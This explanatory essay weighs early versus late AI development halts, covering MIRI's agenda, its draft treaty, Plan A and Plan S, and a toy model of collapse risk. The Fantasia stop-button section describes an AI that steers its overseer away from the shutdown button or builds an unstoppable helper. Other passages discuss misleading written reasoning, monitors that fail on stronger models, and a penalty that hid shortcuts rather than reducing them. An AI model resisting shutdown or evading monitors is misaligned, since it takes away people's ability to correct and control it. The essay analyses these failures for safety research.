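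That result, in which timing makes only a small difference, assumes a one-year pause and steady forgetting. It does not cover the case where everything researchers know fails at the danger line. Timing can matter much more under other assumptions. In the simpler model, with a three-year pause and a steep slope, it more than doubles the chance of success.

### Which kinds of lesson might last?

Both models use one number for transfer, but some kinds of lesson may last much longer than others. Researchers might learn how to train an AI system to behave, how to measure whether it is behaving, or why AI systems go wrong. Governments and companies might learn how to inspect and restrain AI development.

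Developers probably have to show again at each level that their training methods work. Barak and Pope both accept that some methods will need repair or adjustment as AI advances. One of Barak's readers was less hopeful, pointing out that models often look good when developers push them lightly towards a target and then go wrong when developers push harder. If training methods do become less effective in this way, the best place to test them is near the line, which gives a late pause an advantage.

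Some tools for measuring AI are already becoming less useful. Pachocki has said that OpenAI can rely less on its models' written reasoning than it used to. But how long a tool stays useful depends partly on what people choose to build. The Plan A author who gave the transformer example suggests that countries in a verifiable slowdown might agree to ban models that reason in a form nobody can read. Developers could make up for the lost ability by using more computing power. People could then still read models' reasoning at levels of ability where they otherwise couldn't, although a model might still learn to write misleading reasoning.

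Researchers also have plenty left to measure in weak systems. Another of Barak's readers said the optimists' case would be more plausible if humans fully understood GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. If researchers can't explain how it works, they can make progress on explaining AI without a stronger model, though an explanation of GPT-2 might not help much with a very different kind of mind.

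Knowledge of how failures arise may last longer, especially when it concerns the training process rather than a particular model. In any system that learns from scores, penalizing the visible signs of a problem could remove the signs without fixing the problem. This could hold for a superintelligence even though the exact figures from Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning will not carry over.

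MIRI's own warnings depend on some lessons carrying over from weak AI. It expects training to produce the wrong goals in superintelligence for reasons that already apply to weak AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the misbehaviour of existing chatbots in support. So they can't consistently hold that nothing transfers. They could reasonably say that weak models are useful for ruling methods out but much less useful for showing that one is safe. If a method can't make a weak model honest, there is little reason to expect it to work on a stronger one, but a method that works on a weak model may still fail on a stronger one.

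This difference weakens the case for waiting. Researchers can discard many bad methods using the models they have. Stronger models would let them discard more, but if transfer drops sharply once models become dangerous, no amount of success with weaker models would show that the remaining methods work.

Institutional practice depends least on how capable the models are. Inspectors who learn to check whether a data centre is training a forbidden model can use much the same skills on the next generation of models, and officials who have agreed on who gives the order to stop do not have to renegotiate that when the models improve. Governments can practise all this while mistakes still do little harm, which is a reason to start some kind of restraint early even if the most informative technical work comes later.

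Bad habits would carry over too. Companies that have spent years finding and patching faults may trust that routine most just after it stops working.

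## What research would fill the halt?

A long, early halt would be useful only if people spent it learning how to align a superintelligence without building one first. Supporters think most of this work would have to be theoretical. If nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence is aligned, researchers can be confident that it is only if they understand the system well enough to predict what it will do.

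### The space probe

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, compares the problem to building a space probe. Engineers can correct a probe's software after launch, but only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs corrections are all working. NASA therefore takes precautions that would be absurd for a messaging app, such as having three teams independently write the same program, with the spacecraft following the majority when the versions disagree. Soares thinks a smarter-than-human AI would also have parts that must work the first time, including the parts that let people correct it.

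Alignment researchers have no theory of minds comparable to the theories of gravity, heat and radio that probe engineers use. Other people have tested those theories many times, so the engineers can work out what will happen to a new probe before it flies.

More testing before deployment may not make up for this. Two researchers used a simple search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the program would never have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

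Soares and his MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted to understand exactly what problem an aligned AI has to solve and why a given AI would solve it. They thought researchers could start on the first question at once, but that the second had to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems. A halt meant to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely would keep anyone from building those systems, so it would probably have to let researchers draw up designs and study them without running them.

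Their model for this kind of research is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by working through the tree of every possible continuation. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description shows what a practical chess program approximates.

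Soares uses this to test whether people understand a problem, by asking if they could write a program that solves it on an unlimitedly large computer. They could for chess, but Soares said he could not write one that would make a smarter-than-human AI put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He thinks people are still in Poe's position on alignment.

### The broom and the button

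One problem on the agenda is how to build an AI that accepts correction. Soares illustrates it with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and then can't make it stop.

Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron ends up full and 0 if it doesn't. If it has a 90% chance of success, its expected score is 0.9. Mickey adds a stop button and a rule that if he presses it, the broom scores points for stopping instead. He then has to decide how many points the broom should get for stopping.

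| Points for stopping after a press | Expected score if Mickey doesn't press | Expected score if he does | How the broom can score more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Keep Mickey away from the button |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Get Mickey to press it |
| Whatever it would have expected from carrying on | 0.9 | 0.9 | It gains nothing either way |

The last rule removes the broom's incentive to influence whether Mickey presses the button, but it still lets the broom build a helper that has no button. Suppose the helper has a 91% chance of filling the cauldron. If Mickey never tries to stop the work, the broom's expected score rises to 0.91. If he does try, the rule gives the broom the score it would have expected from carrying on, which is now also 0.91. So the broom builds the helper, and Mickey can no longer stop the water.

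Soares wanted a rule that lets people switch the system off, gives the system no reason to influence whether they do, and gives it a reason to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no rule that did all three. The last rule in the table fails because the broom chooses as if there were no chance that anyone would press the switch.

Mickey could easily miss this flaw in testing, because until the broom had the chance to build a helper, it would stop every time he pressed the button. But a researcher can find the flaw on paper, without building a broom.

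### Trusting a smarter successor

Another problem in the agenda arises when an AI designs its own replacement, because the result depends on how well the first AI judges the second. The first AI can't check everything its successor would do, because if it could predict every choice, the successor would be no smarter than it is. So it needs some general reason to trust the successor, and an obvious one is that the successor reasons the same way it does and that this way of reasoning is sound.

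Formal logic makes it hard for an AI to justify trusting its successor. Suppose both AIs act only on what they can prove, using the same rules. To guarantee that everything its successor proves is true, the first AI would have to prove, for every statement P, that if the rules can prove P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, if the rules can prove this about a particular P, they can also prove P itself. An AI that could give this guarantee could therefore prove any statement, including 0 = 1, so its rules would be worthless.

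An AI can vouch for a successor that uses weaker rules than its own, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the last. Soares and Fallenstein reported only partial solutions. They accepted that the problem might look peculiar to formal logic, since practical AIs have to reason with probabilities, but said many of the same obstacles had appeared in early systems for doing that. It is much less clear what this means for neural networks, which nobody programs with rules of proof.

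### What Soares thinks most researchers miss

In 2022, Soares asked whether each of about a dozen plans for making AI safe would still work after the sharp left turn. He wrote much of this as imaginary conversations with the plans' supporters and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

One plan is to train AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that this would be useful, but asks what would keep an AI truthful once its abilities had grown far beyond those it had in training. He thinks nobody knows how to keep such an AI pursuing even a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, whereas truthfulness involves murky questions about what counts as manipulation.

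Another plan is to train a second system to read what the first one knows and raise the alarm if the first begins to consider deceiving people. Soares compares this to scientists scanning our ancestors' brains throughout their evolution. The scientists might get very good at reading the visual cortex, then find their tools nearly useless once our ancestors started doing abstract mathematics. If the second system did keep up with the first, it would have to be a powerful mind itself, and people would need a way to trust it too.

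Soares makes an exception for work on understanding the insides of neural networks, which he supports although he thinks it aims too low. He also likes Wentworth's idea that different minds may arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, people might learn to find a concept inside an alien mind and direct the mind towards it. Soares doubts that the idea is right, but thinks it would solve a big part of the problem if it were.

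These criticisms depend heavily on the assumption that a sharp left turn will happen. If Barak is right that each model will be much like the one before, a truthful AI may need to stay truthful only until developers have trained and checked the next one.

Soares called the problem "normally hard", not extraordinarily hard, and complained that hardly anyone was working on it. He expected the kind of theory that MIRI supported to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress. But only three to six people were doing that work, and he thought fifty might finish sooner.

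### Who could recognise the answer?

MIRI doubts that a rich government could buy a solution, partly because of how organisations work. Someone would have to pick the few experts able to recognise a safe solution from a crowd of people with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas, and would already need that expertise to do so. The experts would also need the power to reject bad proposals, even if at first that meant rejecting every one. MIRI does not think there are enough such people.

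More time might not help either. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years to work, would choose a "plausible-sounding non-solution" that kills everyone at the end. If he is right, even a very long halt would only postpone the disaster unless something about the researchers changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like to make alignment researchers smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. A better thinker can sometimes succeed after fewer failures. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could observe its effects on satellite clocks. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch themselves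 rationalising, and might stop expecting an idea to work when it won't. They would also have ordinary human feelings, which nobody knows how to give an AI.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page, lists selecting or editing embryos and editing genes in adult brains among the possible methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan's prospects very uncertain. Children born from these embryos would take about two decades to grow up, so the embryo methods would make sense only with a long halt. Even adults with enhanced minds would probably need years or decades for the work, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to win a race against AI companies. They add that people who dislike the idea can still support a halt and argue about enhancement afterwards.

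tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a very short argument for enhancement. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level. So making them more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is weaker than it looks. People who were not clever enough to make computer chips would be in no danger from AI at all. Smarter people would be better at alignment and also better at building dangerous AI, so enhancement looks safer if a halt is already in force.

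It would also leave ordinary people unsure whom to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody can check whether an alignment proposal written by an AI is safe, but most people could not check one written by an enhanced human either. They could look at how often that person had been right about other hard problems, but they would have to hope that this record carried over to a problem where any mistake could be disastrous. They would at least have better grounds for trusting the person's motives than an AI's.

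### MIRI stops putting theory first

MIRI's main focus has shifted away from theory. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, the programme Soares and Fallenstein described. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on more engineering-heavy alignment research, and in its 2024 strategy update it made policy and communications its top focus.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It continued to support some technical research. For 2026, MIRI planned to work out in detail how to halt superintelligence development and to help others warn their own audiences.

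A lack of money does not seem to explain the change. MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research ambitions (MIRI, 2024). Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of a $6 million target, but in early 2026 it received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

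If the theory would take generations to develop and superintelligence may be only a few years away, it makes sense to try to delay superintelligence first. But a halt would then begin with very few people doing the research it was meant to allow.

### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks a halt would make alignment research worse. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she argues that nobody gets a complex system, such as a car or a piece of software, exactly right on the first try. Researchers therefore need to see how an AI behaves, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023, when she was writing, would have limited them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well.

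She thinks the work done before researchers had capable models shows what to expect from a pause. By her account, it taught them very little about aligning powerful AI and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the belief that AIs will rigidly maximise some score. She expects that false but plausible speculation would become orthodoxy during a pause if theorists had no way to find out when they were wrong about real systems.

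Belrose also thinks the comparison with a space probe holds only if AI improves very suddenly. If each system is only a little more powerful than the last, people can use well-tested AIs from one generation to help align the next, and they get more than one try.

She is optimistic about this feedback because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She thinks that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost certainly make it less likely to do so, since the plot would not help it earn good ratings. But there is reason not to rely on this, because when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the penalty made the model's shortcuts less visible but no less common.

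One of Belrose's readers thought she had drawn the wrong lesson from MIRI's failure. A method with a small chance of success will usually fail, and its failure doesn't show that a different method has any chance at all. MIRI's theory might have had a small chance of solving the real problem, while training chatbots to be polite might solve some other problem.

Since 2023, stronger models have given researchers new things to study, including written reasoning, as Belrose would expect. But a halt today would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4, so they would lose less feedback than under the pause she argued against.

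The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who found a partial solution to the shutdown problem, has come to a view similar to Belrose's. In an email that Soares published, he wrote that philosophy and mathematics had been useful but had, perhaps temporarily, "run their course". He had turned to experiments with image classifiers. In one, the training pictures showed faces whose expressions always matched a word written on them, so a program could learn to read either the face or the word. The researchers then gave it pictures such as a smiling face labelled "SAD", and wanted it to detect both possible lessons and ask which one people meant. Armstrong thought this work had greatly improved his theoretical understanding. Soares thought asking about unclear cases was worth doing, but could not see how it would help anyone direct an AI after the sharp left turn.

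### What has theory produced?

Theoretical work has mostly produced sharper questions, partial answers and proofs that some approaches can't work. By 2014, researchers had designed programs that can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's code, without letting a cheat exploit them. Others had shown that no program can approximate one attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2016, MIRI researchers found a method called logical induction, which assigns steadily better probabilities to such statements before anyone has proved them, but it is far too slow for practical use.

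None of this is a way to align a real AI. One MIRI employee thought the agent foundations work had been a clear success, because its ideas became basic to later discussions of how agents work. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

This record weakens the case for a halt that depends on theory, but very few people produced it, and they worked without the mathematical help that AI can now provide.

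### Can existing AIs help with the theory?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

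Most alignment problems lack a precise statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has had one for more than 160 years. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to make an AI reason as though it might be flawed in dangerous ways, but no equation yet captures what that means. They said it was hard to find a good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, partly because nobody was sure what properties such a method should have. Soares complained in 2022 that most alignment researchers "aren't really asking questions whose answers would really help us". On this view, a machine that could prove almost anything would be of limited use until somebody worked out what to ask it to prove.

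AI could still help people find the right question. Mickey's third rule sounded sensible until someone noticed the helper without a button. Theorists could propose a definition of safe shutdown, have an AI search for absurd consequences, and revise the definition the same day. This would give them some of the feedback that Belrose says theory lacks. It would help show whether their ideas are consistent, but not whether they apply to real AIs.

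Researchers would not need to trust the AI's motives to use its proofs, because a checker such as Lean rejects a false step no matter who wrote it. MIRI's objection to getting help from unaligned AIs is therefore weak for proofs, but it is much stronger when an AI suggests what to prove. An AI could offer a definition of safety with a subtle gap, then correctly prove that some design meets the definition.

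Soares and Fallenstein saw a similar danger in 2014. They thought people who understood probability theory might safely ask a machine for faster ways to apply it. But people who had never heard of probability would take a much bigger risk by asking it for "good ways to revise how confident you are", because they would not know what a good answer looked like.

Existing models therefore seem ready to help with theory, which weakens one reason for waiting. They may be much worse at choosing research questions, judging by their failure to design useful evaluations for METR. A stronger model might choose better, but this is also the part of the work where people would find it hardest to tell whether the model had misled them.

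## Why set no end date, and could such a halt last?

Nobody knows when researchers will work out how to align a superintelligence, with or without help from AI. If a halt had a fixed end date, companies would go back to building more capable AI on that day whether or not anyone had worked this out. Supporters of an early halt therefore want it to last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence.

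Under the invented numbers used earlier, a deadline would often come too soon. If theory advances at 0.05 a year, a ten-year halt has a 39% chance of producing the crucial discovery, and in the other 61% of cases development restarts without it. If the discovery hasn't come by then, it is just as likely in year eleven as it was in year one, so another ten years would also have a 39% chance of producing it. Anyone who thought the first ten years worthwhile would have the same reason to want ten more.

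If companies knew the end date, they could also stockpile chips and plan training runs to begin as soon as the halt ended, which would make the first months afterward especially dangerous.

Governments might prefer a term they can renew. A government unwilling to accept a halt with no end date might agree to ten years and later to more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, had a fixed term until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But a fixed-term halt would lapse if governments couldn't agree to renew it, so a government that wanted to restart would only have to refuse an extension. Under an open-ended halt, it would have to persuade the others that the condition for lifting the halt had been met, or withdraw.

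An open-ended halt could also last long after it stopped being useful. The calculation above assumes that everyone knows the rate of progress, but in practice ten years without a discovery would be some evidence that theory was not advancing. Lifland thinks even a full shutdown should aim to reach superintelligence eventually, probably within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain threats in the meantime.

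### What would MIRI stop?

MIRI's technical governance team has described in detail what it wants governments to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt that would last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, who criticised MIRI's book.) Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provided a draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

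They would have preferred to limit what a new AI can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | Anyone may train it without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
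| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, unless officials make a specific exception |

Developers could train an existing model further, but with no more than 10²³ operations.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the upper limit allows. The treaty would therefore do more than freeze AI where it is, because nobody could normally train another general-purpose model on that scale. Scher and colleagues want this margin because they don't know how much training would produce a dangerous AI and they expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect.

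Governments could enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored group would be of little use for training a banned model.

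Limits on computation would not be enough on their own for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. One big discovery could shorten this time, since the transformer brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

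The draft would therefore also ban or monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop AI from improving. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could track much of the research through interviews and whistleblowers.

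People could keep using existing AI models. Researchers could build AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, and officials could allow larger training runs for things like self-driving cars and safety tests. Barnett and Scher expect the range of permitted uses to grow as people understand AI better.

Alignment research could continue too, but it might sometimes be hard to separate from the restricted research. A good theory of how minds work could also reveal a cheaper way to build one. Officials would then have to decide whether to restrict research that the halt was meant to make time for.

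All this would have to apply almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to impose sanctions first and, as a last resort, to use sabotage or military strikes against its data centres.

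### Who would decide that it was over?

Barnett and Scher would lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They say researchers do not yet have even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence, and probably do not know all the problems they would have to solve.

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts might need to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the AI. World leaders could add their own requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

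Politicians would make the final decision. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, with a technical body under it. Either government could veto a change to the training limits, and both would have to agree to amend the treaty. If they disagreed about whether alignment was solved, the halt would continue.

Scher and colleagues give no number or test for any of the suggested conditions. They don't say how many years of success would be enough, or how many experts could dissent before consensus was lost. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can design a test for a theory that does not exist. But an impatient government could then declare the condition met, while a cautious one could always ask for more.

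The conditions also conflict with the argument for an early halt. During the halt, researchers could build a record only with weak AI. If lessons from weak AI carry over poorly, they would learn little about superintelligence from years of success. A consensus would not be enough either if Yudkowsky is right in predicting that ordinary researchers would eventually choose a plausible idea that kills everyone. So the conditions could be met while superintelligence was still as dangerous as MIRI fears.

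MIRI could answer that a team whose theory correctly predicts, in advance, how very different kinds of AI will behave has much better evidence that it understands something general than a team that repeatedly patches chatbots until they behave. An exit condition based on such predictions would fit the argument better than one based on years of success. But it still could not include the most important prediction, which is what an AI will do when it really can take over.

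Leaders might also end the halt for reasons unrelated to alignment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to weigh the danger of letting it succeed against that of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Even MIRI's halt would probably not end all at once. Barnett and Scher suggest that an international scientific project might eventually develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. Carlsmith argues in his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, and this would apply to the international project too. Governments would need to be able to stop the project again after allowing it to start.

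### Climbing before the long wait

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released the main rival proposal, Plan A, a scenario that delays superintelligence to 2040. The project presented it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe its deal between the United States and China as a ban on runaway improvement in AI.

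Under Plan A, AI becomes as good as top human experts after about five years. Developers then keep it at that level and have these AIs work on alignment. They build superintelligence only once people are very confident they can align it, which takes about another five years in the story.

Plan A therefore also ends when a condition is met, since 2040 is a guess about when people would be ready and not a deadline. It differs from MIRI's halt mainly in how capable AI is during the long wait. MIRI wants people to wait while AI is still weak, whereas Plan A would have them wait with expert-level AIs helping.

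Plan S, the full shutdown, is also milder in its authors' preferred version than MIRI's halt. It would stop progress for at least three to five years and then let AI advance more slowly than under Plan A. One author called Plan S "a serious proposal" that might even be better than Plan A.

Lifland prefers Plan A, mostly because he doesn't trust the deal to last. If it fell apart after three years, people under Plan A would have had three years of help from improving AIs and would have studied systems closer to being able to take over, while under Plan S they would have gained time but done much less useful work. He therefore thinks that, for any given length of deal, it is better to let AI improve, as long as developers can improve it with high confidence in its safety.

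The choice between the plans therefore depends on how likely the deal is to last and whether letting AI improve early on is both safe and useful. Lifland says that if the deal were very unlikely to fail, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

### How long might a deal last?

Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within five years, with a wide margin of error. He thinks collapse and weakening contribute about equally, which puts complete collapse at a little under 20%. One of his co-authors on the plan cites an estimate of about 50% for collapse or serious weakening within ten years.

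If these figures are right, the deal would grow more stable with age. It would have a 60–65% chance of lasting five years and a 50% chance of lasting ten, so if it survived the first five years, it would have only about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. But these are judgements about an untried treaty, and small differences between them may not mean much.

Arms control has a mixed record. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an indefinite ban on most of their intermediate-range nuclear missile systems. The agreement lasted about three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. Barnett and Scher say an AI halt would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after a change of president.

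Scher and colleagues try to make leaving the treaty difficult. A country would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. Afterwards, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules might restrain a small country. The United States and China seem much less likely to give up their data centres, and either could wreck the treaty by leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

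It isn't clear which plan would be more stable. Lifland guesses that Plan A would be, since better AIs could help people invent technologies for verifying and enforcing the deal, though he says AI progress might also be destabilising in other ways. One of his readers suspects the opposite, because a ban on training new general AI is an obvious place to draw the line, and governments may find it harder to agree on another once they have let developers cross it.

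### A ban or a series of judgements?

Another reader defended Plan S because it is simple. Governments would tell companies not to train new AI until there was a very strong consensus that it was a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep judging whether the next step was safe, while companies kept their momentum and expected to take that step. The reader thought that nobody knew how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones, and that Plan A would work only with much better government than people now expect. Governments already treat human cloning as something to avoid, which suggests that a simple prohibition can last.

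Cloning is an easier case, because few people stand to make a fortune from it and no country fears losing a war because it lacks clones. But the point about judgement is good, and Lifland partly agrees. He thinks the first phase of Plan S would be harder to mess up, and that under Plan A somebody is more likely to misjudge how fast to go and cause a catastrophe. But he adds that anyone who wants to restart after a shutdown will eventually need a system for making the same difficult judgements.

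The early halt therefore only postpones these judgements. The delay could still be valuable if regulators used it to learn. They would also get some practice under MIRI's draft, which requires them to approve medium-sized training runs and decide which methods are acceptable.

Plan A aims to improve the judgements by making much more information public. In one version, companies would publish all their training code and algorithms so that outside experts and rival companies could check their safety claims. But secret projects could also use this information. One Plan A author estimates that about 38% of the progress in AI would leak to them in a usable form under this version, compared with 7% if companies and governments guarded their methods as closely as possible.

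A third reader doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best safety methods every time, over many years, to AIs as capable as top experts. Companies have already made mistakes in training weaker models, and a similar mistake with these AIs could do far more damage. A ban would also require good enforcement at every company, but inspectors would have to find out whether a large training run was happening, which is much easier than finding out whether the resulting AI was honest.

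### Would AIs find the right answer?

Plan A depends heavily on AIs doing alignment research. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors wrote that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve almost all the remaining problems, so people should mostly hand those problems over to them. The author conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

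Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this approach. The first AIs able to do the work might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need either AIs that were already aligned or a way to get useful work from unaligned ones. They think each of these is unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether either had worked.

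Soares objects that under Plan A, people working with AIs would converge on wrong answers. This could happen even if no AI tried to deceive them because, as Wentworth argued about human ratings, rewarding convincing research would leave the errors that people don't notice. Hundreds of AIs and researchers might then agree with one another for the same bad reason.

However, Yudkowsky expects the same of ordinary human researchers working alone, so keeping AIs out of the work doesn't by itself solve this problem. An early halt would help because people would reach their wrong answers more slowly and have longer to find the mistakes before acting on them. But AIs could help find mistakes as well as make them, at least in work that people can check, such as proofs.

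Lifland's second test is about which kind of work is holding alignment back. One of his readers thinks the best alignment research is not limited by the things AIs do well now or are likely to do well soon. If so, Plan A would take on the danger of building stronger AIs for little benefit. But expert-level AIs could save decades if alignment mainly needs large numbers of experiments and careful checking.

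### What would a collapse leave behind?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, worries about what would happen if the deal collapsed. Plan A slows AI software improvements but lets countries build far more computing power. The extra computing power would help developers keep their AIs easy to monitor. But Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the added hardware to flammable structures that a city builds to help control a fire.

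In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A country breaking the deal could also use training methods that companies had discovered but regulators had banned.

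How much this matters depends on how dangerous the burst would have been anyway. Davidson says that if it already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it much faster would add little danger. But if the risk was 10%, partly because a shortage of computing power would have prevented a runaway burst, the extra hardware could make the burst much more dangerous. MIRI's leaders therefore have less reason than most people to count this against Plan A.

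Plan A includes a safeguard against this problem. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country could then destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the burst could be over. The victim would also have a strong reason to hesitate before attacking, because it would probably lose its own data centres in return. Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation to prevent attacks, whereas this safeguard requires a country to attack despite that fear. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

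Davidson leans towards freezing computing power first and letting software improve slowly, though he isn't sure about this and remains sympathetic to Plan A. If the freeze turned out to be the wrong choice, countries could build more hardware later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does and that AI might become harder to monitor as it improved.

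An early halt could also leave in place the means to advance AI quickly if the halt ended. MIRI's draft lets factories keep making AI chips, because people would still want to run existing models. The council could limit production, and the ban on research would leave fewer powerful new methods ready to use. But Scher and colleagues admit that a country with plenty of chips might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, starting again might take a decade or more.

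One Plan A author thinks a shutdown that dismantled chip production might be at least as good as Plan A. Its weakness is that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which might gain little advantage while computing power is plentiful, might gain a large one after the world had given most of it up.

### The model with collapse added

The earlier model compared pauses of fixed lengths, but a halt with no end date will last only as long as governments keep to it. To add this to the model, suppose the halt has the same risk of collapse every year. A 50% chance of collapse within ten years corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.069. The halt succeeds if researchers make the crucial discovery before the halt collapses.

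Chance of success = (1 − h)(θ + a) / (θ + a + c)

Here c is the yearly rate of collapse, and the other letters mean what they did before. If the yearly rates are 0.05 for discovery and 0.069 for collapse, discovery comes first in 0.05/0.119, or 42%, of cases.

The table uses the same invented inputs as before, including the 20% risk of catastrophe before a late pause. "No transfer" corresponds to the cliff described earlier, and "slight" and "strong" transfer correspond to the early and late ends of the slope.

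| Chance that the halt collapses within ten years | Early halt, no transfer | Early halt, slight transfer | Late pause, strong transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 85% | 76% |
| 25% | 63% | 68% | 70% |
| 50% | 42% | 46% | 59% |
| 75% | 27% | 30% | 47% |

If the halt never collapses, an early halt's chance of success approaches 100%, while a late halt's never exceeds 80%. As collapse becomes more likely, speed matters more, and the late halt becomes the more likely of the two to succeed.

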